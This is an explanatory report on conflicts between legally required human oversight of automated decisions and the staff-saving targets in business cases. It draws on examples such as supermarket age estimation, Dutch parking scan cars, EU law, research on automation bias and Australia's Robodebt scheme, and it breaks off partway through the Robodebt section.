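# When required human oversight of AI conflicts with automation targets, and how to settle it before development

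## Oversight duties, automation targets and where they collide

Organisations often approve artificial intelligence (AI) projects to reduce human work. They may still need human oversight, meaning arrangements that let a person understand, question, override or stop an automated system, because the law requires it or because mistakes would have serious consequences. Some projects cannot provide this oversight and still save the work that justified them. An organisation can still change the plan if it notices this conflict when approving the project, but after launch it has usually spent the money and moved the staff.

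### Age checks at the self-checkout

British supermarkets ran into this problem with alcohol sales. A customer who scans a bottle of wine at a self-checkout has had to wait for an assistant because the Licensing Act 2003 requires a "responsible person" to approve the sale, according to techUK's *How digital age verification can transform the self-checkout*.

In the first half of 2022, four members of the Retail of Alcohol Standards Group (RASG), a retailers' body, tested a way to avoid the wait. They tested it in a regulatory sandbox run by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. In such a scheme, an authority lets companies test a product under supervision, sometimes with rules temporarily waived. A camera photographed the customer's face and software from Yoti estimated their age, which took around three seconds according to Euronews (2023). Each retailer set its own minimum for the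 estimate, between 25 and 30. If the estimate was above the minimum, the customer passed the age check without an assistant. If it was below, an assistant checked the customer's documents or, in the shops, the customer could prove their age with Yoti's app.

RASG (2023) counted about 99,800 people who used the technology, about 46% of those buying age-restricted goods other than tobacco at the trial's checkouts and collection lockers. At most 46% of checks were therefore done without staff, since people who looked too young still went to an assistant. Staff workload rose at first, while customers needed help, but fell over the trial as a whole. The retailers identified no underage sales. In 50 test purchases by 18- and 19-year-olds, the software correctly sent every buyer for a manual check.

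This is decent but limited evidence. The retailers wrote the report and wanted the law changed. Fifty tests without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Two of the retailers paused the age estimation for five weeks because of a configuration fault, and the camera angle excluded customers 1.5 metres tall or shorter, including wheelchair users. The software also could not recognise a drunk customer or an adult buying for a child. The assistant had been watching for both, so the job the technology was meant to relieve involved more than checking ages.

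Between January and March 2024 the government consulted on changing the Act. Of 251 respondents, 56% favoured allowing technology such as age estimation to assist with the check, and 68% thought a person should always make the final decision where the technology suggested that a customer might be underage. The supermarkets' design already required this. It was approve-only automation, in which the system may grant a request alone but only a person may refuse one. In its *Licensing Act 2003* consultation response, the UK government still refused to allow age estimation because it had no framework of standards that covered the technology. Businesses could not use it, "even for testing purposes".

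Since 15 September 2026, licensed premises may accept digital proof of age, such as an identity app on a phone, according to the law firm TLT's *Digital age verification now in force* (2026). Hardly anyone used the app in the 2022 trial compared with the camera, but uptake may well grow now that the app is legal, as the retailers predicted. The change does not extend to age estimation, according to *Digital Proof of Age for Alcohol*, a briefing by the Association of Convenience Stores. The part of the project that had saved most of the staff time is therefore still unlawful.

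### How a target enters the business case

A business case is a document that justifies a project by comparing its expected benefits with its costs and risks. In an AI project, much of the expected benefit may depend on the automation target, which is the share of cases the system is expected to handle without people, or the share of staff time it is expected to save.

The simplest automation target is a percentage of cases to automate. Other targets are based on the number of staff. Trelleborg, a Swedish town of 40,000, automated decisions on social benefits and cut its caseworkers from 11 to 3, according to the Eticas Foundation, a group that audits algorithms. A target can also be based on speed. Trelleborg's entry with OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation, advertises a decision within one business day.

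Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 applications a year, each taking a caseworker 20 minutes, and the business case assumes that software will handle 80% of them alone. The promised saving is 80,000 × 20 minutes, or about 26,700 hours, which is roughly 17 full-time posts at 1,600 hours each. Now suppose the law requires a person to decide every refusal, and three in ten of those 80,000 applications end in refusal. Staff take back 24,000 cases, the automated share drops to 56%, and the saving shrinks to about 12 posts. The software works as well as before, but the business case overestimated how many decisions the office could hand to it.

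How an automation target is expressed affects how hard it is to resolve a conflict with oversight duties. An office can easily revise a percentage. A target for cutting posts is harder to undo, because the people who would have done the reviewing may have left. A promise to answer within seconds leaves no time for a person to read the file.

### Where the person stands

"Human oversight" covers very different jobs. A person can decide each case, with the system only preparing or recommending, can monitor a system that acts by itself and intervene when something looks wrong, or can step in only after a complaint. A business case may budget for one of these jobs when the law requires another.

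Dutch parking enforcement involves all of these. At least 40 municipalities use camera cars that read parked vehicles' number plates and look them up in a national register of parking rights. A supplier says the cars can check 1,200 vehicles an hour. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) studied the practice in *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026). Where the software finds no parking right for a plate, an enforcement officer decides whether to issue a fine. In four of the nine municipalities that described their process, the officer always decides at a desk, from photographs. In three, the officer sends a colleague to check on the street when in doubt, and in the other two someone always goes to look.

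Monitoring relies on automatic limits, which the authority calls circuit breakers, that halt the fines and often bring in a person. One of the country's four largest cities stops after three fines to the same car in two weeks and flags the case for investigation. Another municipality has no such limit and relies on the driver to get in touch. Municipalities also review fines when drivers object. The authority estimates that they receive 500,000 to 750,000 objections a year and uphold 300,000 to 450,000 of them. In January 2025, seven of the nine municipalities still expected the driver to pay while the objection was pending, though a few have since changed that.

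Review on complaint uses the least staff time and deciding each case uses the most, so the automation target favours review on complaint. But that approach saves time partly by leaving the people harmed by errors to find them, and it misses everyone who pays without objecting.

### What EU law demands

Two EU laws largely determine which of these jobs a project must provide for. Article 22 of the older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists the exceptions: express consent, necessity for a contract, or authorisation by law, each with safeguards that may include a right to human intervention.

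A decision is "solely" automated if no human has real influence on the outcome, so it still falls under Article 22 when an employee clicks "confirm" on whatever appears. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch authority, takes the same position. The organisation needs meaningful review by someone with the time, information, competence and authority to change the result. A business case that counts on saving that person's time would remove what keeps the decision lawful, unless one of the exceptions applies.

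Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. By March 2026, a draft compromise in the Council, where the member states negotiate, had dropped those amendments, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The United Kingdom has already replaced the article in its own version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D.

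The newer law is the EU AI Act, which places special duties on high-risk systems, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 concerns design and falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. The provider must also enable them to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and overlook evidence against it.

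None of this requires a person to approve every output. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and for some systems a trained person who watches and can intervene may be enough. It requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The user of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

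The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. The deployer can decide how to organise its staff, so the Act does not set a number of reviewers or a time per case. The business case still has to include the people assigned to oversight, because they cannot do that work if the project abolishes their posts.

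The AI Act leaves other legal duties in place. A recruitment tool with a stop button, clear instructions and a well-trained supervisor who watches its overall performance might satisfy Article 14 of the Act. But if the tool rejects applicants without anyone reviewing their applications, and no exception applies, the employer still breaches Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 22 already applies, but the duties for high-risk systems do not yet. Those duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates,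 such as medical devices. Many projects that organisations approve today will still be running on those dates, so a business case that covers several years of savings should include the cost of oversight from then on.

### Two kinds of conflict

Sometimes the law forbids automation, as it did for the supermarkets and, in most lawyers' view, for Trelleborg. Swedish law gave decisions on benefits to municipal committees, which could delegate them to an employee. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation*, everyone who had assessed the question, apart from Trelleborg and its own lawyers, concluded that a committee could not delegate these decisions to a machine. The objection applied even though Trelleborg's system was a programmed case handler that did not learn from data. The town's entry with OECD OPSI nevertheless describes its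 methods as fully in line with Swedish administrative law. State agencies faced less difficulty because a legal change in 2018 allowed them to automate decisions.

In other projects, no rule prevents the automation, or the formal rule is easy to meet, and the problem is the system's risk profile: how likely its errors are, how much harm they do, and whether anyone can catch or reverse them in time. The EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, also ties oversight to risk, with more formal and fail-safe arrangements where the risk to people is high and lighter ones where it is low.

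The Dutch scan cars show that a system with good technical figures can still have a weak risk profile. Their software reads plates very accurately. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens worked through an example in which 0.2% of scans end in a wrong fine. At 370 million scans a year, that makes roughly 750,000 wrong fines, or about 15% of all fines issued. The example includes a guess about drivers who never object, but the authority's general estimate, that more than 10% of the 3 to 5 million annual fines are wrong, is based on the objections that municipalities uphold. The authority lacked the data to say whether officers on foot had done better.

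Each error does modest harm, but errors can repeat because a driver learns of a fine by post, days later, and the car may pass again in the meantime. One resident reported a new number plate, which the municipality failed to record properly, and received nine unjustified fines and a wheel clamp. An officer had approved every fine, so these errors got past a human check. At least for routine cases, most of the municipalities had removed the officer on the street, who could see that somebody was unloading a van or had a disabled parking card behind the windscreen. The officer at the desk sees only what the scan car's camera recorded in passing. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economic institute ZEW, complained to Andrews that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea, and the scan-car errors support his view.

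Identifying which kind of conflict a project has is useful because the remedy for one does little for the other. Good results do not make a forbidden system lawful. The supermarkets were refused even though their trial had no known underage sales. Legal permission also does not make a system's errors rarer or easier to reverse. A project can have both problems, in which case it has to solve both.

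### Possible responses

The simplest response is to lower the automation target and check whether the smaller saving still justifies the project. An organisation can also split the decision, letting software do the part the law and the risk profile allow and a person do the rest. For example, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepts that, without special legislation, a public body may let software select cases by risk if it has first examined and dealt with the danger of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses the selected cases.

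The organisation may be able to achieve the same goal by another legal route, such as an exception in the law or a different technology that the rules already accept. If the doubt concerns safety, it can gather evidence, for instance through a staged release that starts with full human review and reduces it only once there is agreed evidence that the system is safe. If the obstacle is a rule that seems out of date, the organisation can ask the authority for a waiver, usually for a limited time and under supervision. If the saving depends entirely on skipping required human review, the organisation should stop the project.

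## What human review costs and what hurried review achieves

An organisation can estimate before approval what human review will do to a project's savings:

yearly saving = N(h − r × c) − F

N is the number of cases a year, and h is the current cost of staff time per case. After automation, a person still handles a share r of the cases at a cost of c each, and the system costs F a year.

### A claims office

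A hypothetical insurance office settles 100,000 claims a year. Each claim takes 12 minutes of staff time at €40 an hour, so the staff cost per claim, h, is €8. The system would cost €250,000 a year.

| Design | Share a person handles (r) | Cost of handling one (c) | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 0% | none | saves €550,000 |
| Nine-minute review of every claim | 100% | €6.00 | loses €50,000 |
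| Approve-only automation, staff decide the rest | 30% | €8.00 | saves €310,000 |
| Thirty-second review of every claim | 100% | €0.33 | saves about €517,000 |

The nine-minute review cuts staff costs by €200,000, which is less than the cost of the system. Reviewing every claim breaks even at 8.25 minutes per claim. The thirty-second review looks almost as good as full automation, and it lets the office say that a person sees every claim. A manager with an automation target therefore has a reason to prefer it.

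An office can measure c before it buys anything. Some US states check food-benefit decisions before paying out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites one state where experienced caseworkers needed under 5 minutes to check a household's income. In timing exercises there, a broader check took about 7.5 minutes.

The cost also depends on whether reviewers know where to look. Chohlas-Wood simulated reviewers searching cases that a statistical model ranks as risky, with and without an AI tool that flags specific discrepancies. At $40 an hour, reviewers without flags cost about seven times as much as those with flags, in the median state, to bring payment errors below 6%, the rate at which states must start to share the cost of benefits. That ratio assumes that a flag takes 5 minutes to check and leads to a correction in 80% of real errors, while each part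 of a case searched without flags takes 10 minutes, with a 50% chance of success. The flags kept their advantage in most states when Chohlas-Wood varied these numbers, but nobody has yet shown that AI can flag such errors reliably.

The share r is hard to guess from a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%, probably because the second system's mistakes were easier to pick out in advance. If staff in the claims office handled the extra cases at the full €8 each, the difference would cost about €77,000 a year.

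To estimate r, an office can have experts grade a sample of the system's answers, then release only the kinds of answers whose error rate is within a set limit. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) develops such a method and derives a minimum for the expert effort it requires. The grading also costs money, so it belongs in the business case.

### When errors cost more than staff

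In the table, every design is equally accurate. If the software instead gets 2 percentage points more claims wrong than staff do, and an average error costs €400 to correct, the 2,000 extra errors cost €800,000. Full automation then goes from saving €550,000 to losing €250,000. Each automated claim saves €8 of staff time but adds €8 of expected error costs (2% of €400), so the office's loss is the amount it paid for the system.

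Approve-only automation would lose the same €250,000 if the claims it approved had the same extra error rate. But all its errors would be payments the insurer did not owe, so they would hurt the insurer rather than the claimant and may cost less than €400 each.

What the thirty-second review is worth depends on how many errors it removes. Per case, the value of a review is

L × [e × d − (1 − e) × s]

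where L is the cost of an error and e is the system's error rate. Reviewers correct a share d of the wrong decisions and spoil a share s of the right ones. Suppose staff used to get 3% of claims wrong and the software gets 5% wrong, or 5,000 a year. A thirty-second review costs so little that it beats no review at all once it removes 84 errors. To bring the whole project back to zero, it has to remove 709. That is 14% of the software's errors if reviewers never spoil a correct decision. If they wrongly change just 1% of the 95,000 correct ones, they add 950 errors and have to catch about 33% of the wrong ones to compensate. A business case that includes a quick review relies on a catch rate like this, usually without stating one.

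### What reviewers catch

Experiments on automation bias give some idea of how many AI errors reviewers catch and how many correct AI results they wrongly overturn. In one laboratory study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for ligament injuries in 200 knee MRI scans. They read the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI diagnosis on the screen and once without, in random order. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The AI alone was right on about 91% of the scans, so clinicians using the AI were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone.

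Even so, the AI misled clinicians in 132 of the 8,000 assisted readings, where they had been right without help but gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. These readings made up 45.5% of all clinicians' mistakes with the AI. Clinicians outside sports medicine were misled most, an average of 4.5 times each compared with 1.6 for the experts, but they also gained most from the AI's corrections. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them.

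The study's breakdown of outcomes implies that clinicians reached the right diagnosis in about two thirds of the readings where the AI was wrong, and a wrong one in fewer than 1% of those where it was right. If reviewers in the claims office did as well, they would remove about 2,700 more errors a year than they added. The nine-minute review, which lost money in the table, would then leave the office about €240,000 better off than before the project, while full automation would lose €250,000.

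The thirty-second review should not be credited with the same catch rate. The clinicians took 9.4 seconds per scan with the AI and 14 seconds without it, so they still spent two thirds of their normal time. For a claim, nine minutes is three quarters of the normal time, and thirty seconds is 4%. The clinicians were also answering a single question about each scan in a test, with no patient in front of them.

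Other reviewers did much worse against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A product that was wrong this often would probably not stay in use, so these figures are better evidence of how strongly advice influences people than of error rates in a clinic.

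### Time pressure and rare errors

A hurried reviewer may follow the system too much and also overrule it for no good reason. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both were of the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

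The system's help raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, with larger gains at 2 seconds than at 10. They would have scored 92.3% by agreeing with it every time, so they must have rejected at least one in seven of its correct answers. Reviewers who did this in the claims office would create far more errors than they could remove. Claims staff should do better, because they know their work better than members of the public know strangers' faces, but an office cannot assume that a reviewer does no harm.

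Participants changed their answers more often at 2 seconds than at 10. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors, but the system made only two errors at each speed, too few for a reliable test.

Time limits also weaken a reviewer's own judgement. In *The PERFORM Study*, resident doctors answered 73.2% of questions on obstetric and gynaecological cases correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. A reviewer who cannot work out the answer in the time available has little to check the system's answer against. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that AI helps doctors less when their workload is heavier, but this result was exploratory and not statistically significant.

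Most system errors are also rare. At a 5% error rate, a claims reviewer sees 19 correct decisions for every wrong one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 programmers who each gave six tasks to an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they resolved just 28 of 71 hidden defects.

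They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairs, so the difference does not prove that five more minutes would have caught the remaining defects. Their confidence was not a reliable sign of success, since they rated it four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 misses.

Visible failures made the programmers more careful, but perhaps not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if attention does fade after a single good result, an office reviewer with a good system will seldom be at their most careful when an error arrives.

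Experience with the system may not help much either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly sorted into high and low responders to a medicine. Both groups responded alike, and the physicians saw the result of each treatment, but they still struggled to learn that the system was wrong.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Real reviewers may know their cases better and have more to lose from a mistake, but they also do the work for months rather than an hour, which could make their reviews worse.

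### Automation bias in law and guidance

The AI Act responds to automation bias mainly by requiring awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the Act's history does not explain why. They see a mismatch in responsibility, because the awareness duty falls on the provider while the bias arises among the deployer's staff. A provider does not control a deployer's decision to give staff thirty seconds to review each claim.

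The duty is also hard to enforce, because someone would have to prove that an overseer relied too much on the system, and many decisions have no agreed right answer to compare with. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

The knee study suggests that awareness of AI errors does not achieve much by itself. Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the system when the colour-coded confidence on the screen was low. The clinicians were still misled most often when the AI's stated confidence was only 25%.

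The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The paper rejects several common assumptions, including that a decision stops being automated once a person supervises it. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to predict reoffending. Officers had the final say but often followed the tool's recommendation.

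Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the system is acting on its own and to provide effective oversight on that basis. Until a test shows that the claims office's thirty-second review catches errors, the business case should therefore treat it as full automation with an extra cost of €33,000. The legal risk is also similar to that of full automation. When workers have challenged dismissals by algorithm, courts have looked at what reviewers actually did, and American health insurers have faced lawsuits over claims that doctors allegedly denied within seconds.

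### When a reviewer makes a good system worse

Better conditions for reviewers may not be enough, because some studies suggest that the reviewer is the weaker part of the human-AI combination. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was small (0.23 standard deviations).

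That average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, adding a person made results worse by 0.54. One research team in the sample used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves over the AI. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so it is probably now better than people at more tasks.

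Later studies mostly fit this pattern. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 people recruited online. The questions tested knowledge, reading of long texts and detection of deception. The model got 68.9% right, and a rule that chose between the human and AI answers based on confidence got 69.3%. The gain was small because the AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence did not show which ones.

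Specialists also struggle to judge when to overrule AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw the AI's answer, which differed from theirs in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They were right 95.9% of the time when they accepted it, but only 31.7% of the time when they rejected it. Even professors of ear medicine were right in only 42.3% of the cases where they rejected it. A 2024 trial summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gave some of its 50 physicians a language model to help with written cases. They scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

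In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a randomised trial on reports of nerve and muscle tests, the AI alone scored 0.70 out of 1 for quality. Physicians scored 0.94 whether they worked without the AI or reviewed its drafts. Full automation would have made those reports much worse.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. People tend to treat the AI's advice as fresh evidence even when it rests on information they have already used, so they count the same facts twice. If the AI's information overlaps heavily with the person's, the AI alone outperforms an assisted person as soon as it is more accurate than the person alone. With less overlap, the AI has to be clearly better than the person before that happens.

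A reviewer who can phone the claimant or inspect the damage can therefore add more than one who sees only the file that the software has processed. Likewise, the Dutch parking officers can add more on the street than at a desk.

### Dropping review or redesigning it

Evidence that a reviewer adds nothing justifies dropping the review only if the law allows the decision without one. Where Article 22 of the GDPR requires real human influence, poor results show that the office is not meeting the requirement, and removing the reviewer would make that worse. The office then has to redesign the review, give the decision back to staff or stop.

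Where the law leaves a choice, the office should compare how staff alone, the system alone and the two together perform on its own cases. Dropping case-by-case review makes sense if the system alone does best even when reviewers have enough time and information, and if people can get the remaining errors corrected. A poor result from reviewers given only thirty seconds per case is weak evidence against review, because thirty seconds may be too short.

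The comparison should also weigh errors by the harm they do. Most of the experiments count every mistake equally, but a reviewer who adds ten errors of €100 and prevents one of €5,000 reduces the total loss by €4,000. After the office drops the review, it needs to keep checking a sample of decisions, since a system that is better today may get worse when the claims or the rules change.

One redesign is to show people fewer cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy in their study let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added a negligible benefit beyond that division of work.

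In the claims office, suppose the system passes its least certain 30% of claims to staff at full cost, and that these contain 80% of its 5,000 errors. The system makes the other 1,000 errors on claims it decides alone. If staff get 5% of their claims wrong, they add 1,500 errors, for a total of 2,500. The office made 3,000 errors before the project. The yearly gain is therefore €310,000 in the formula plus €200,000 from fewer errors, which is almost as much as the thirty-second review appeared to save.

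The result depends on the system being less confident in the cases it is more likely to get wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, as was largely true in the study by Xu and colleagues, the 30% of cases sent to a person would contain only 30% of the errors, and the office would lose €250,000 again. This design also cannot be used where the law requires a person to decide high-confidence cases, for example every refusal.

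Another option is to hide the AI's answer where it tends to mislead. The knee researchers estimated from the existing answers, without rerunning the test, that withholding the AI's diagnosis on 16 of the 200 scans would have cut the misled readings by 41.7% and the corrected ones by only 3.2%. Total mistakes would have fallen by just 8.6%. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, have since explored a similar approach for predictions that may be less accurate for some groups of patients.

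A better interface is a less certain remedy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average. An office that judges a new tool by whether its reviewers like it could easily conclude that it improves accuracy when it doesn't.

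The reviewer's job may also need to change. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or focus on borderline cases. They also wanted a clear description of their task and contact with other overseers.

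An office can measure the catch rate of whichever design it chooses by planting claims with known errors in the reviewers' normal work. It should also plant correct decisions, to see how many the reviewers wrongly change. The scholar Ben Green has proposed requiring public bodies to produce such evidence before they rely on human oversight. A few hundred planted claims would cost little compared with the €250,000 the office is about to spend each year, and the office would learn whether thirty seconds is enough while it can still change the plan.

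## Robodebt: a savings target that the law did not allow

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who, by its calculations, had received too much in welfare benefits. Australians call the scheme Robodebt. A computer program that used no machine learning matched benefit records with tax records, spread each person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported.

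The calculation was unlawful, and officials had argued about the legal problem for months before ministers approved the scheme in March 2015. The Department of Human Services, which paid and checked benefits, designed the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and the law behind it.

### How averaging replaced investigation

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office had only employers' figures for the year. If the annual figure was higher than the income someone had reported, the person might have been overpaid. The figure could not show whether an overpayment had happened or, if it had, in which fortnights.

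Experienced officers used to ask employers and recipients for income details and weigh what they received, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme. If they still could not establish the fortnightly income, they could average the annual figure as a last resort. According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), found that staff averaged "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and with other information to support the result.

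In November 2014, Human Services had data matches for 260,000 people from the latest financial year but only enough staff to investigate about 30,000 a year. It also had a backlog of 866,857 unexamined cases from the three years to mid-2013, which would have taken 29 years to clear at that rate.

Robodebt left out the investigation. The computer averaged the annual income, and the department invited the recipient to correct the result. If the recipient did not reply or had no proof, the department used the average and demanded repayment of the difference. Officials still called averaging a last resort, but the department now used it when a recipient failed to answer, without an officer first looking for better information. As with the Dutch parking fines, people had to find the errors that harmed them, and some needed evidence of their earnings from 2010.

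Suppose a caterer employs a casual worker all year. For 13 fortnights she gets no shifts, correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In the other 13 she earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefit. The department averages her annual income of A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, someone earning that much should receive only A$50. The department therefore asks her to repay A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights without work, or A$5,850 in total, even though she owes nothing.

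Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits work irregular shifts or claim between jobs. It can make a debt too small or too large, but in December 2014 Human Services' own analysis of the backlog showed that it increased debts by 13% overall. The error can be much larger in individual cases, such as that of the caterer's worker, whose entire debt is false.

The law required debts to be calculated from fortnightly income, which the department could usually establish only through staff work or the recipient's own evidence. It did not require an official to approve each debt, and an official who checked the computer's arithmetic and clicked "confirm" would not have made the debts lawful.

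### The idea and the first legal advice

The idea came from Human Services' compliance branch in early 2014. In a minute that June, its officials wrote that the obstacle was departmental policy, not legislation, because the policy allowed averaging only as a last resort. In July, one of the department's lawyers raised concerns about the debts' accuracy and suggested telling people about a possible debt without naming an amount. The director developing the idea commented that this would appear to "defeat the purpose".

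Human Services discussed the proposal with Social Services in October 2014. On 7 November, Social Services' policy staff advised that the method was flawed because it did not follow the legislation, which required employment income to be assessed by fortnight. They could not see how anyone would defend debts calculated this way in a tribunal or court, particularly when Human Services had the power to get the income information from employers.

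A Social Services lawyer gave more cautious advice on 18 December, writing that averaged debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody passed either piece of advice to Human Services before Christmas. By then, Human Services officials had drafted a proposal and marked on its checklist that no legislation was required. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that they had consulted the department's lawyers about that answer.

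### A$1.2 billion and the staff to earn it

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services in December 2014 and asked for ways to protect the integrity of welfare spending. On 15 January 2015, Human Services completed a brief for its minister, Marise Payne. Officials estimated that one proposal in the brief would save A$1.2 billion gross, more than three times the value of the debts raised by all targeted compliance reviews in 2013–14. They expected these savings to more than cover the cost of all the other proposals. They also wrote that averaging would need a change to policy and possibly to legislation.

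On 20 January, Social Services sent Human Services written objections to the proposal, one of which was that neither current policy nor legislation supported it. Two days later, officials from both departments discussed the proposal by phone. Andrew Whitecross of Social Services said that averaging could identify cases worth checking, but that staff would still have to find out when people had earned the money. He added that small discrepancies were unlikely to reflect misreporting and would cost more to investigate than they were worth, so the savings estimate should exclude them.

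Whitecross said that Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for the proposal, did not dispute these points. Withnell replied that his department lacked the staff to collect the information and could not reach A$1.2 billion without the smaller discrepancies.

Whitecross had described a lawful design, in which the computer selects cases and people investigate them. That design would have met a smaller savings target. The promised A$1.2 billion averaged about A$1,400 per case, so investigating many of the smaller cases could have cost more than it recovered. Saving the full amount depended on leaving out the investigations that would have made the debts lawful.

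Changing the law would have been difficult because most of the money was in old cases, so the change would have had to be retrospective. In a brief conversation, Social Services' lawyers doubted that retrospective legislation that disadvantaged recipients would withstand scrutiny. The government was also planning a new payroll reporting system that would allow fortnightly income to be assessed exactly, but Human Services did not expect the system's full benefits until 2018 or 2019, and it would not help with the backlog.

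The department could also have accepted a smaller saving. On 23 January, Withnell wrote to his superior, Malisa Golightly, that the measure could still go ahead under existing arrangements, at a higher cost. Golightly agreed but preferred to keep this option "up our sleeve" as a contingency.

### How the legal problem disappeared from the proposal

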